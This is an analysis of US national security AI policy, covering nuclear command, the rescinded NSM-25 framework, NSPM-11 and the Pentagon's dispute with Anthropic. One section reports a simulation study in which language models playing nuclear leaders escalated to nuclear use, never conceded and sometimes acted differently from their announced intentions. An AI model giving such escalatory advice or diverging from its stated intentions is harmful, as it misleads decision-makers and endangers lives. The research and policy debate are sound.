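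Suppose the officer confirms the alarm and a general passes it to the president, who has about ten minutes to respond. Planning software has reduced several hundred possible strikes to the three that would destroy the most enemy missiles. The list doesn't include waiting because nobody requested that option. The president picks the smallest strike, officers check and send the order, and crews launch the missiles.

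This sequence would probably have complied with the framework's clause. People confirmed the warning, presented the options, made the decision and carried it out. But both the belief that an attack was under way and the list of possible responses came from the software. The president might have waited if the general had reported a 50% chance of a false alarm.

A person can catch a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Soviet satellites reported that five American missiles were on their way, and Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning to be false. He had grounds for doubt because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he knew that the satellite system was new. An officer who sees only a percentage lacks these grounds. The experiments on passport officers, cadets and radiologists give little reason to expect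 such an officer to reliably spot a wrong answer.

The framework's other rules might have helped. Warning software would almost certainly have counted as high-impact under the general definition, so the military would have had to test it and train its operators. But a Chief AI Officer could waive those practices, and none of them required planners to include waiting among the options.

### Simulated crises

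The most detailed recent evidence on how AI models handle nuclear crises comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

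On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The models received the options as verbal descriptions, but Payne scored them on a scale with all-out nuclear war at 1,000. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

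The table shows how often each model crossed three thresholds on the scale.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 sides, including both sides of the game against itself, so 7% is a single case. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars occurred because the accident rule escalated actions that were already extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. The scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above the use of tactical weapons, so the first column may include some players that only made threats.

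Payne also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. Signalling covers alerts, posturing and demonstrations, so this figure is not the rate of nuclear use.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. If planning software had the same tendency, it might leave compromise off the president's list of options without being told to.

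The second is that GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A military that tested such a model in unhurried exercises could misjudge the advice it would give in a real emergency, when the president might have only minutes to decide. Payne similarly concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario.

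The threats also worked poorly. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action, and only 18% of the time after an action at or above the tactical threshold. An adviser that expected such threats to make these opponents back down would usually have been wrong.

The study is a limited guide to real decisions. The models played leaders, and Payne did not test whether their advice would change a person's mind. He gave the leaders personalities, including one with a high tolerance for risk, which may have encouraged escalation. The deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. The study had no human players for comparison, the models had nothing at stake, and all three models now have successors.

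In a 2024 study that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

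These results are a good reason not to let current language models choose a nuclear response, a step nobody in the US government has publicly proposed. They are weaker evidence against using software to classify satellite images, because that task involves no bargaining with an enemy. Planning software falls in between, because drafting options requires some assumption about how the enemy will react.

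### The case for AI in warning and planning

Congress listed benefits of AI in section 1638: stronger security for early warning networks and strategic communications, more efficient planning "to reduce the risk of collateral damage", and better modelling of how weapons work, which helps the government maintain its stockpile.

The simplest argument for using AI in nuclear warning is that it could give the president more time to decide. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that or less. Detecting, assessing and reporting the launch uses up part of that time. If AI cut the assessment from four minutes to one, the president would have three more minutes to ask questions, wait for radar or call the other side. But commanders could come to expect a faster decision, in which case people would not get the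 extra minutes.

AI could also prevent false alarms. It can compare a heat signal with thousands of past fires and rocket tests, or detect that an intruder has tampered with a data feed. A military that refused such tools would still depend on older software and tired officers, and both have made mistakes too. In 1979 a training program made a full Soviet attack appear on American warning screens, and officers had to check the sensors to confirm that no missiles were coming.

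Planners could use software to compare the fallout from many more combinations of weapon, target and weather than they could calculate by hand. Software could also help them anticipate an opponent. In Payne's games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed the opponent's actual move by an average of 85 points on the scale. But under deadlines, all three models made serious mistakes. Gemini noted that an opponent's empty threats might hide a real strike, then predicted another threat just before the opponent attacked.

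In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed an automated nuclear response system, arguing that faster weapons were leaving leaders too little time to decide. Such a system could still retaliate if an attack killed the president, which might deter the attack. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them.

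The framework would have ruled this out because, even if a president had decided in advance that the system should retaliate, no human would be in the loop when it did so. The drafters gave no public explanation. One possible reason, based on the invented alarm figures, is that about once every ten years a system that launched on its own warning would risk starting a nuclear war by mistake.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that he wanted AI to help the command reach decisions faster but that it must never make those decisions itself. His position fits the framework's clause and, like the clause, leaves open how much the people deciding can see of the reasons behind the software's output.

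### What bills in Congress would prohibit

In 2023, before the framework existed, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed a law banning autonomous systems from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Robertson, in *Lawmakers propose banning AI from singlehandedly launching nuclear weapons*, pointed out that Defense Department policy already prohibited this but saw logical reasons to affirm the ban. One reason is that a new administration can change a policy, as happened to the framework's clause in June 2026.

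The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 NDAA on 10 June 2026. The draft prohibits the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. It largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The senators' bill allows exceptions if another statute provides for them.

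Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the committee's measure essentially bans using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The quoted wording is narrower because it applies to the decision. If a president ordered a strike and software then checked the order, sent it and fired the missiles, a lawyer could argue that a human had made the only decision. The president in the earlier example, who was given a misleading alarm and a list of three strikes, would easily comply. The committee's wording also omits decisions to stop using nuclear weapons, which the framework's clause covered.

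A statute would still have advantages over the framework, because a president could not rescind it and the committee's ban does not require proof of intent to remove a human.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, would go further. It would forbid the Defense Department to use AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or to carry out a launch or detonation. The ban would cover the automated launch that the committee's wording might allow, and probably also the software that reduced several hundred strikes to three, at least if those strikes had different targets.

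The targeting ban would stop planners from using AI to find targets farther from cities, even though Congress has suggested that AI planning might reduce collateral damage. Whether the ban is justified depends on how well planners can check the software's suggestions. They have weeks to do this in peacetime, but only minutes if the software produces new targets during an attack.

A less noticed part of Gillibrand's bill might do more for the president in the example. It would create a category of "high-consequence" AI that needs written approval from a senior official. The definition mentions any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications, which would plausibly include warning software. Each approved system would need an accountable person with the "practical ability" to override it and, as far as technically feasible, access to the information behind its important outputs.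 An officer with that access could find out why the software reported an attack.

The bill lists nuclear target selection and launch among the uses that need senior approval, but another section bans both. The ban would presumably prevail, but Congress would do better to remove the overlap. Warning software is not on the list of uses that the Secretary of Defense must designate as high-consequence, so the secretary might argue that designating it is optional.

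The table compares the main texts by the part of a nuclear decision for which they expressly require a human role or prohibit AI.

| Text | Warning and advice | The decision | Carrying it out | Selecting targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and the framework | Yes, if critical | Implied | Yes, if critical | Only if critical to informing the president |
| Biden-Xi statement | No | Yes | No | No |
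| Section 1638 | No | Implied | Yes | No |
| Senate committee's 2027 draft | No | Yes, to start nuclear use | Unclear | No |
| Gillibrand's bill | Senior approval, if designated | Implied | Yes | Yes |

As of mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 NDAA, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

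### What still binds

The framework's nuclear clause ended with the rest of the framework on 5 June 2026. The public text of NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons, so it neither repeats nor rejects the promise to keep a human in the loop.

Section 1638 is still law, and the president cannot rescind it. Its position on who carries out a nuclear order is firm, but a court would be unlikely to enforce the section because it only declares a policy about what AI "should not" do. It also sets no penalty and requires no reports.

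The Defense Department's nuclear safety and security rules do more in practice to keep humans involved. They are decades older than NSM-25 and require, for example, at least two authorised people for work that gives access to a nuclear weapon. Launching a land-based missile also takes coordinated action by several officers. These rules did not depend on the framework, so its rescission left them in place, although the department could change them.

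Directive 3000.09's requirement of appropriate levels of human judgment also applies to nuclear weapons, because the directive does not exclude them. But it does not usually cover software that assesses a warning or drafts a strike plan.

The remaining protection is therefore stronger for launching the weapons than for the information that leads to a launch. No public rule now specifically requires a person to assess an AI-generated nuclear warning before it reaches the president. Officers presumably still do so, because the warning system relies on crews and established procedures, but many of those procedures are classified.

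The commitments outside law and regulation are easier to abandon. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review set out the Biden administration's policy, and a later administration can adopt a different one. Cotton's speech does not bind his successors at Strategic Command. The Lima statement is a political promise between two leaders, one of whom has since left office, and there is no means of checking whether either country keeps it.

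NSPM-11 provides an indirect argument for keeping people in nuclear weapons decisions. It requires the department's update of Directive 3000.09 to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which it defines as a "succession of individuals". Software is not an individual, so a system that replaced a launch officer would arguably break the chain. The argument is weaker for warning and planning, because an analyst who advises a commander need not be in the chain of command.

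The White House may have dealt with nuclear weapons in NSPM-11's classified annex, which was meant to address "sensitive national security issues". An annex could restore the framework's clause word for word, or allow more automation than the clause did, without the public knowing.

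## The framework under the new administration, January 2025 to June 2026

The framework stayed in force for more than sixteen months after Donald Trump returned to office, although he revoked the executive order behind it on his first day. During that time, its twelve minimum practices took effect, the Defense Department adopted an AI strategy that was in tension with several of them, and the United States went to war with Iran. Agencies published little about how they applied the framework, and the clearest evidence comes from the intelligence agencies.

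### How NSM-25 survived

Executive Order 14110 had told officials to draft a memorandum and submit it to the President. Biden signed the result, NSM-25, which opens by stating that it "fulfills" the order's instruction (White House, 2024). Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but this did not revoke the memorandum. Officials had already finished the task the order gave them, and the memorandum drew its force from a president's signature, so it would remain valid until a president withdrew it.

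The revocation left parts of the framework citing an order that was no longer in force. For example, the framework defined a Chief AI Officer's duties partly by citing the revoked order. But it also cited a statute and listed duties of its own, so agencies still needed the officer.

Trump started two reviews that could have ended NSM-25 quickly. His order of 20 January required the national security adviser to examine every national security memorandum from Biden's term and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. Three days later, Section 5 of Executive Order 14179, reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, required three White House advisers to immediately review actions taken under Executive Order 14110. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy, or propose doing so.

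This second order required a review before officials terminated any of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI, though Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes it as telling them to terminate all of the measures. An agency head could not rescind a president's memorandum, so a reviewer who objected to NSM-25 could only recommend that Trump withdraw it.

Neither review is publicly known to have reached a conclusion about NSM-25. Before the handover, the Institute for Law & AI noted that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day, but that national security policy often changes little between administrations. In *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, a 2025 Just Security podcast recorded after OMB had issued new civilian rules, the host counted the memorandum among the Biden policies that remained in place.

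The table shows the framework's status at each main event.

| Date | Event | Status of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | The Director of National Intelligence issues an AI directive | In force, and the minimum standard for intelligence agencies |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | In force without its parent order |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | In force, with a review under way |
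| 3 April 2025 | OMB replaces M-24-10 | In force, but still citing the old civilian rules |
| 22 April 2025 | Minimum practices fall due | In force, including the practices |
| July 2025 | White House publishes its AI Action Plan | In force |
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Department adopts its AI strategy | In force, though the strategy's public text does not mention it |
| 28 February 2026 | War with Iran begins | In force |
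| 5 June 2026 | Trump signs NSPM-11 | Rescinded |

The Deputies Committee is not publicly known to have used its power to amend the framework in this period.

### The deadline of 22 April 2025

From 22 April, agencies had to follow the minimum practices before using any high-impact AI, including tools they already had. If the border agency had not tested its traveller-scoring tool by then, it should have stopped using the tool or obtained a waiver. No agency is publicly known to have switched off a tool for this reason, or to have announced that it was now following the practices.

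Nineteen days before the deadline, OMB had replaced the civilian rules with M-25-21, which also required minimum practices for what it called "high-impact AI". The new administration evidently did not object to such practices in principle. But M-25-21 gave civilian agencies a year to adopt them, so on paper a tool on a classified network needed its safeguards almost a year before a similar civilian tool did. Nothing in M-25-21 permitted agencies to delay the safeguards the framework required, though an agency lawyer might have guessed that the White House would soon relax the framework too and advised colleagues to wait.

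The national security adviser, the White House official responsible for receiving agencies' inventories and waiver reports, also changed. Trump removed Mike Waltz from the post on 1 May 2025, nine days after the deadline, and gave it to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who kept his existing job. The National Security Council lost dozens of staff later that month. Agencies that submitted a poor inventory, or none, may have had little reason to expect any follow-up.

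### The intelligence agencies' directive

Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed the intelligence agencies' AI directive three days before the handover. The directive required the agencies' joint Chief AI Officer to write a common set of risk rules that included at least the framework's restrictions and minimum practices. Agencies had to report waivers within three days to that officer, who had to make them available to the civil liberties official in the Director's office. Agencies also had to audit their AI periodically and record each model in a central registry once the officer had designated one.

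The directive was more specific about human oversight than the framework was, requiring that staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI recommendations when appropriate. An analyst who saw only a name and a score of 94 could have argued that this rule entitled them to see more, since it is hard to challenge a number without knowing where it came from. The analyst would have had a much weaker argument under the framework's phrase "consideration and/or oversight".

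After Trump took office, ODNI amended the directive to reflect several of his first-day orders, including those against diversity programmes, but kept NSM-25 and the framework as the required minimum. This is the best public evidence that part of the new administration treated the framework as binding, because officials kept that requirement while revising the directive to match Trump's orders. They may not have reviewed the text closely, though. The amended version still refers to Chief AI Officers "mandated" by Executive Order 14110, which one of the orders it cites had revoked.

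The directive shows what the agencies were required to do, but it is much weaker evidence that they complied. No public version of the joint risk rules is known, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Chief AI Officer finished them.

The agencies' website is even less informative. Its *SI Ethics* page lists the document as the "Framework to Advance SI Governance and Risk Management in National Security". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI since September 2026. A person or a program therefore seems to have updated the title more than three months after Trump rescinded the framework.

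### Defense and Homeland Security

Five days after the White House released NSM-25, the Defense Department held a kickoff meeting on 66 actions required by the memorandum, its classified annex and the framework, according to DefenseScoop's *How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House’s new rules* (2024). The department's policy office and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office jointly led the work. Matthew Johnson, who ran the AI office's work on responsible AI, was also helping to lead a federal group defining minimum practices for the whole government.

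John Turner, then the AI office's acting deputy chief for policy, told DefenseScoop that the approval process for autonomous weapons was "well positioned to incorporate" the framework's minimum practices. The framework did not make clear whether these practices applied to weapons, but Turner's remark suggests the department expected to apply them in some form. The department did not reissue the directive before the framework ended, so the plan is not publicly known to have had any result.

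The Department of Defense was developing guidance on the minimum practices in late 2024, but no finished version is publicly known. A delay would not have been the department's first on AI policy. Its deputy secretary had ordered a department-wide AI policy in February 2022, and the DoD Office of Inspector General found that both planned documents were overdue and still in draft in June 2024. The framework allowed six months for similar guidance, and the administration changed midway through that period.

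The Department of Homeland Security's January 2025 directive put the department's Chief AI Officer in charge of governance and oversight, according to ExecutiveGov. How the department applied the framework's twelve practices to its classified systems after April is not publicly known.

This silence is hard to interpret because impact assessments, test results and inventories all stayed inside the government. An agency that followed every practice could have left the same public record as one that ignored them. No official is publicly known to have said that an agency stopped following the framework.

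In NSPM-11, Trump later blamed "previous administrations" for bureaucracy that had slowed the adoption of AI. He may have meant the framework, which his own administration had kept for sixteen months and which he could have revoked at any time. AI use grew quickly in that period. The CIA ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and by March 2026 every combatant command was using the Maven targeting system. The public evidence does not show whether the framework was compatible with rapid adoption or whether some agencies did not follow it closely.

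### The January 2026 defence AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo setting out a new AI strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The memo launched seven projects, including one on drone swarms and one on AI agents that would help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. It has a classified annex, but its public text mentions neither NSM-25 nor the framework, both of which still bound the department.

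Under the framework, an agency should not use a high-impact tool unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its remaining risks, and the agency had to assess each tool separately. Hegseth's memo instead made one judgment for all of them, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what its users intend. The memo also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department had to eliminate where they hindered rapid fielding.

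Three of the memo's instructions would have made the minimum practices harder to follow:

- **New models within 30 days.** The department wanted to deploy AI companies' latest models within 30 days of their public release. A unit could test a new model in that time if it had an automatic set of tests ready, but an independent evaluation lasting three months, like the one in the border example, would have been impossible.
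- **A Barrier Removal Board.** This board would meet monthly and could waive "non-statutory requirements". The framework was not a statute, so read literally, this included the minimum practices. But Hegseth could not give a board the power to set aside a president's order, and the framework let only the Chief AI Officer grant waivers. The better reading is that the board could waive only the department's own rules.
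- **Speed as a measure of success.** The memo told the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer to act as a "wartime" official and report monthly on how fast certain projects deployed AI. In 2024 that officer was also the department's Chief AI Officer, the person who had to enforce the minimum practices.

The last change probably mattered most. The framework already gave one official the conflicting jobs of promoting AI and controlling its risks, and the strategy measured progress only on promoting it. The strategy also put pressure on commanders to use AI. Officials were to review the budgets of military exercises that did not make meaningful use of it, but no commander risked losing money for skipping an impact assessment.

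The memo also required the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. AI companies' usage policies usually forbid some uses of their models, but under the new clause a vendor could not prohibit the department from any use that the law allowed.

The clause limited the vendor but did not repeal the department's own rules. Directive 3000.09 still required its reviews, and the framework still prohibited nine uses. Defense One (2026) therefore goes too far in reading the clause to mean that a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that governs force in general. But the clause did remove a second safeguard, because the company that supplied the model could no longer object under the contract if the department dropped or broke one of its rules.

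It is also unclear whether "lawful" included the framework's prohibitions. A command that used an untested model to estimate civilian casualties would have disobeyed the President, but perhaps not broken any statute, and the framework gave outsiders no enforceable rights. A vendor that refused to support the work would have had a weak case.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two limits. The government could not use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

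Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, a step that The Express Tribune (2026) likened to earlier restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. The General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing, also dropped Anthropic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*.

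The government did not stop using Claude at once. US forces used it in the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's deadline. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reported that in June the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. This continued use makes it harder to believe that Claude posed an immediate danger, although a military cannot replace a tool overnight and may temporarily accept a risk if it has no good substitute.

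Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. A federal court in California ruled for the company on one designation.

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the government on the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by a 2018 law on secure purchasing. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

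Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling conflicts with the California decision and gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, no later ruling is publicly known.

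### Who should set the limits

The framework was in force throughout the negotiations, but it would not have resolved them, because Anthropic wanted more than the framework required. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that have passed its reviews, and the framework had no general ban on mass surveillance. Most of the relevant uses counted as high-impact, so an agency could proceed with them if it applied safeguards.

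The government's case rests on accountability. Voters choose the president, who directs the military, and Congress and the courts can restrain both, but nobody elected Anthropic. A company that can forbid one lawful use could forbid others later, perhaps during a war, and commanders need to know in advance that their tools will work. Missile manufacturers, by comparison, do not choose the military's targets. Klare reports that Hegseth insisted only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products.

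The first argument for the company is that requiring uses to be "lawful" rules out little. Many of the limits on military AI were policies that the executive branch could change alone, and the framework's end three months later showed how easily it could do so. Congress wrote most surveillance law before software could search millions of people's purchased location records and messages at low cost, so a use may be lawful only because nobody had thought to ban it. A contract is one of the few limits that the government cannot rewrite alone. The developer may also know better than its customer how often a model fails, which is a reason to keep the model out of weapons until it improves.

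Both arguments are reasonable, and they conflict less than the dispute suggests. The department was entitled to want a supplier without such conditions, Anthropic was entitled to insist on them, and the two could have simply ended the contract. The supply-chain designation went further, because it punished a company for its terms and affected its business with other contractors. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations called the designation legally dubious. The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens that criticism of the designation it upheld, but not Michael Horowitz's practical objection. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he questioned how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

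In the same article, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, separates two questions that were mixed up in the dispute: who controls a system once the military has deployed it, and what the military may lawfully do with it. The government has a strong claim to control deployed systems, since a supplier that could switch off a tool mid-operation would endanger the people relying on it. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits on use, because neither a laboratory nor the executive's own reading of the law is a good substitute.

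Company terms are also a poor substitute in practice, because they bind the government only while it uses that company's product. Once the department turned to other vendors, Anthropic's two limits could restrain only the remaining uses of Claude.

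## What NSPM-11 put in the framework's place

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House memorandum "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The section does not name the framework, but the framework was associated guidance because NSM-25 ordered officials to write it.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the signing called NSM-25 an outdated document that had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. The complaint about ideology has some basis. Two of the eighteen duties the framework listed for Chief AI Officers were to promote "equity and inclusion" in AI governance and to favour uses that would advance "equitable outcomes". But Trump could have deleted these two without touching the prohibitions or the testing rules. The framework had no rule favouring a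 single vendor.

Faster adoption was probably the stronger motive. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described a growing view inside the White House that security agencies were adopting advanced AI too slowly.

### What survived the rescission

Directive 3000.09 remained in effect as the Defense Department's own policy. NSPM-11 orders the department to update it, which implies that the memorandum did not rescind it.

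The intelligence agencies' AI directive of January 2025 is a harder case because it set the framework's restrictions and minimum practices as its own minimum. Section 3(e) of NSPM-11 requires agencies to update their policies after the White House issues new guidance, which suggests that existing policies remain in force until then. If so, intelligence staff must still be able to challenge and reject AI recommendations, because the directive itself imposes that duty. It is less clear whether the directive's references to the framework still have force. A lawyer could argue that the Director of National Intelligence had adopted the framework's practices as the agencies' own, or that an order to follow a rescinded document no longer requires anything.

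The rescission left a gap in the rules for AI used outside the intelligence agencies. While the framework was in force, every federal use of AI had to follow either it or the civilian rules. NSPM-11 ended the framework immediately but allowed 90 days for a replacement, and the civilian rules in M-25-21 still exclude national security systems. If the border agency had obtained its one-year waiver for the traveller-scoring tool on 2 June 2025, it would have had to renew the waiver or complete the independent evaluation by 2 June 2026. After the rescission three days later, no public rule required it to do either.

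### The two texts compared

The table compares the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* with the public text of NSPM-11.

| | The framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine | Three: censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact category | General definition and seven listed activities | None |
| Minimum practices | Twelve | No list; general duties to test and secure AI |
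| Waivers | Chief AI Officer could waive a practice for up to a year | None for safeguards; agency heads may keep a vendor that the memorandum would otherwise exclude |
| Chief AI Officers | One in every covered agency | No role |
| Inventories | Annual list of high-impact uses for the national security adviser | None |
| Public reporting | Waiver totals, added categories and unclassified oversight reports | None on how agencies use AI |
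| Accountable persons | Chief AI Officer, oversight officials, and someone clearly accountable for AI-based decisions | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
| Testing | Realistic tests of each high-impact tool before use, and independent evaluation where practicable | "Rigorous" measures for AI in general; standard methods due by 3 October 2026 |

The three bans in NSPM-11 are stronger than the framework's in some ways. They apply to developing AI as well as using it. Trump also put them in the memorandum itself, whereas the Deputies Committee could have deleted any of the framework's prohibitions at a meeting. The ban on censorship omits the word "unlawfully", which limited the framework's version. A former intelligence officer could therefore call it censorship if an agency used AI to search their memoir for secrets. NSPM-11 does not define censorship, and the agency would presumably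 reply that protecting secrets does not count.

The ban on surveillance is weaker because it covers only unlawful or unauthorised surveillance. If an agency could lawfully buy phone location records and the right official approved, the ban would not stop it from using AI to map the daily movements of a whole city's residents.

NSPM-11 also leaves "ideological bias" undefined. Suppose the traveller-scoring tool wrongly flagged people with Muslim names twice as often as others. The framework required the agency to look for such a disparity and reduce it. NSPM-11 does not require the check, and a cautious official might even wonder whether adjusting the scores would count as embedding an ideology. That would be an odd way to describe correcting an error, but the memorandum gives no guidance.

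NSPM-11's public text contains none of the framework's rules reserving tasks for people. It has no equivalent of the bans on AI making final immigration decisions or unsupervised casualty estimates, and it does not mention nuclear weapons. Agencies may also circulate reports written solely by AI without including the warning the framework required, unless their own policies still require one.

NSPM-11 places responsibility with "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies". The framework had also made military use of AI subject to a "responsible human chain of command", but it went further and required agencies to identify who assessed a system's risks and who was accountable for decisions based on it. Under NSPM-11, if the tool led an analyst to wrongly class a traveller as a terrorist, the head of the border agency would answer for the mistake. The agency would not have to decide in advance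 whether the analyst, the supervisor or the office that bought the tool was responsible for preventing it.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called the three bans among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any US AI policy, but pointed out that NSPM-11 creates no oversight mechanism or reporting duty to enforce them. Existing watchdogs, such as inspectors general, can still investigate, but the memorandum itself makes agency heads responsible for preventing unlawful surveillance, including any they might order themselves.

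Most agencies still have a Chief AI Officer. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* noted that M-25-21 "cements" the position Biden created. But the officer's duties under M-25-21 do not cover national security systems, so the border agency's officer would have to oversee a scoring tool on an ordinary network but not the same tool on a classified one.

### "Steerable" and "controllable"

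NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results, and to correct it when necessary.

The traveller-scoring tool would be steerable if the agency could make it look for terrorists rather than, say, people likely to overstay their visas. It would be controllable if the agency could see how many flagged travellers were innocent, and then adjust the tool or switch it off.

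Both abilities are useful, but neither definition mentions a person, so a second program could do the monitoring. The definitions also don't require anyone to approve an action before it happens, so a system could be controllable with a human on the loop but not in the loop. The agency could show its analysts only a score, or remove the analysts altogether, and still argue that the tool was controllable because an official read the monthly statistics and could change the settings.

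Steerability ensures that the tool does what the agency wants, but it can still harm travellers if the agency gives it a bad objective.

The other two terms concern performance. A reliable system performs "as required" under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its level of performance in varied circumstances, including some its designers did not intend. The agency decides what to require, so if it asked only that the tool recognise nine in ten known terrorists, a version that also flagged thousands of innocent people could pass.

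These duties apply to all AI, including tools that would have fallen outside the framework's high-impact category. NSPM-11 also orders testing work that the framework did not include. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. A separate plan for computing resources should include a test range where agencies could try out systems for security work. The framework let each agency design its own tests, and it set no pass mark, so common methods could be an improvement if they measure harm to people as well as whether the software works.

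### What a vendor can no longer do

Section 2(c) orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether the exception for approved actions covers only modifications. If it does, a vendor could not keep the ability to disable a system even with the government's consent. The White House fact sheet applies the exception to disabling a system too, which is the more practical reading because a vendor may have to shut down a server for repairs.

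A vendor that runs a model on its own computers can stop answering requests even if it has promised not to. NSPM-11 lets agencies use "contractual clauses or other means", so such a promise may be enough to comply. But to take away the vendor's ability to stop service, an agency would have to run a copy of the model on computers the vendor cannot reach.

A vendor may still set limits on how the government uses its product, but the rule takes away the fastest ways to enforce them.

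| What the vendor might do | Position under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Write a limit into the contract | Not expressly barred, but the Defense Department's "any lawful use" clause excludes limits on lawful uses |
| Train the model to refuse certain requests before delivery | Not expressly barred, but the agency might reject the model as not steerable |
| Send an update that adds refusals | Needs government approval if the change is material |
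| Cut off access after a breach | Barred, at least without approval |
| Complain, or sue for breach of contract | Not barred, but the system stays in use meanwhile |
| Decline to sell the next version | Not barred |

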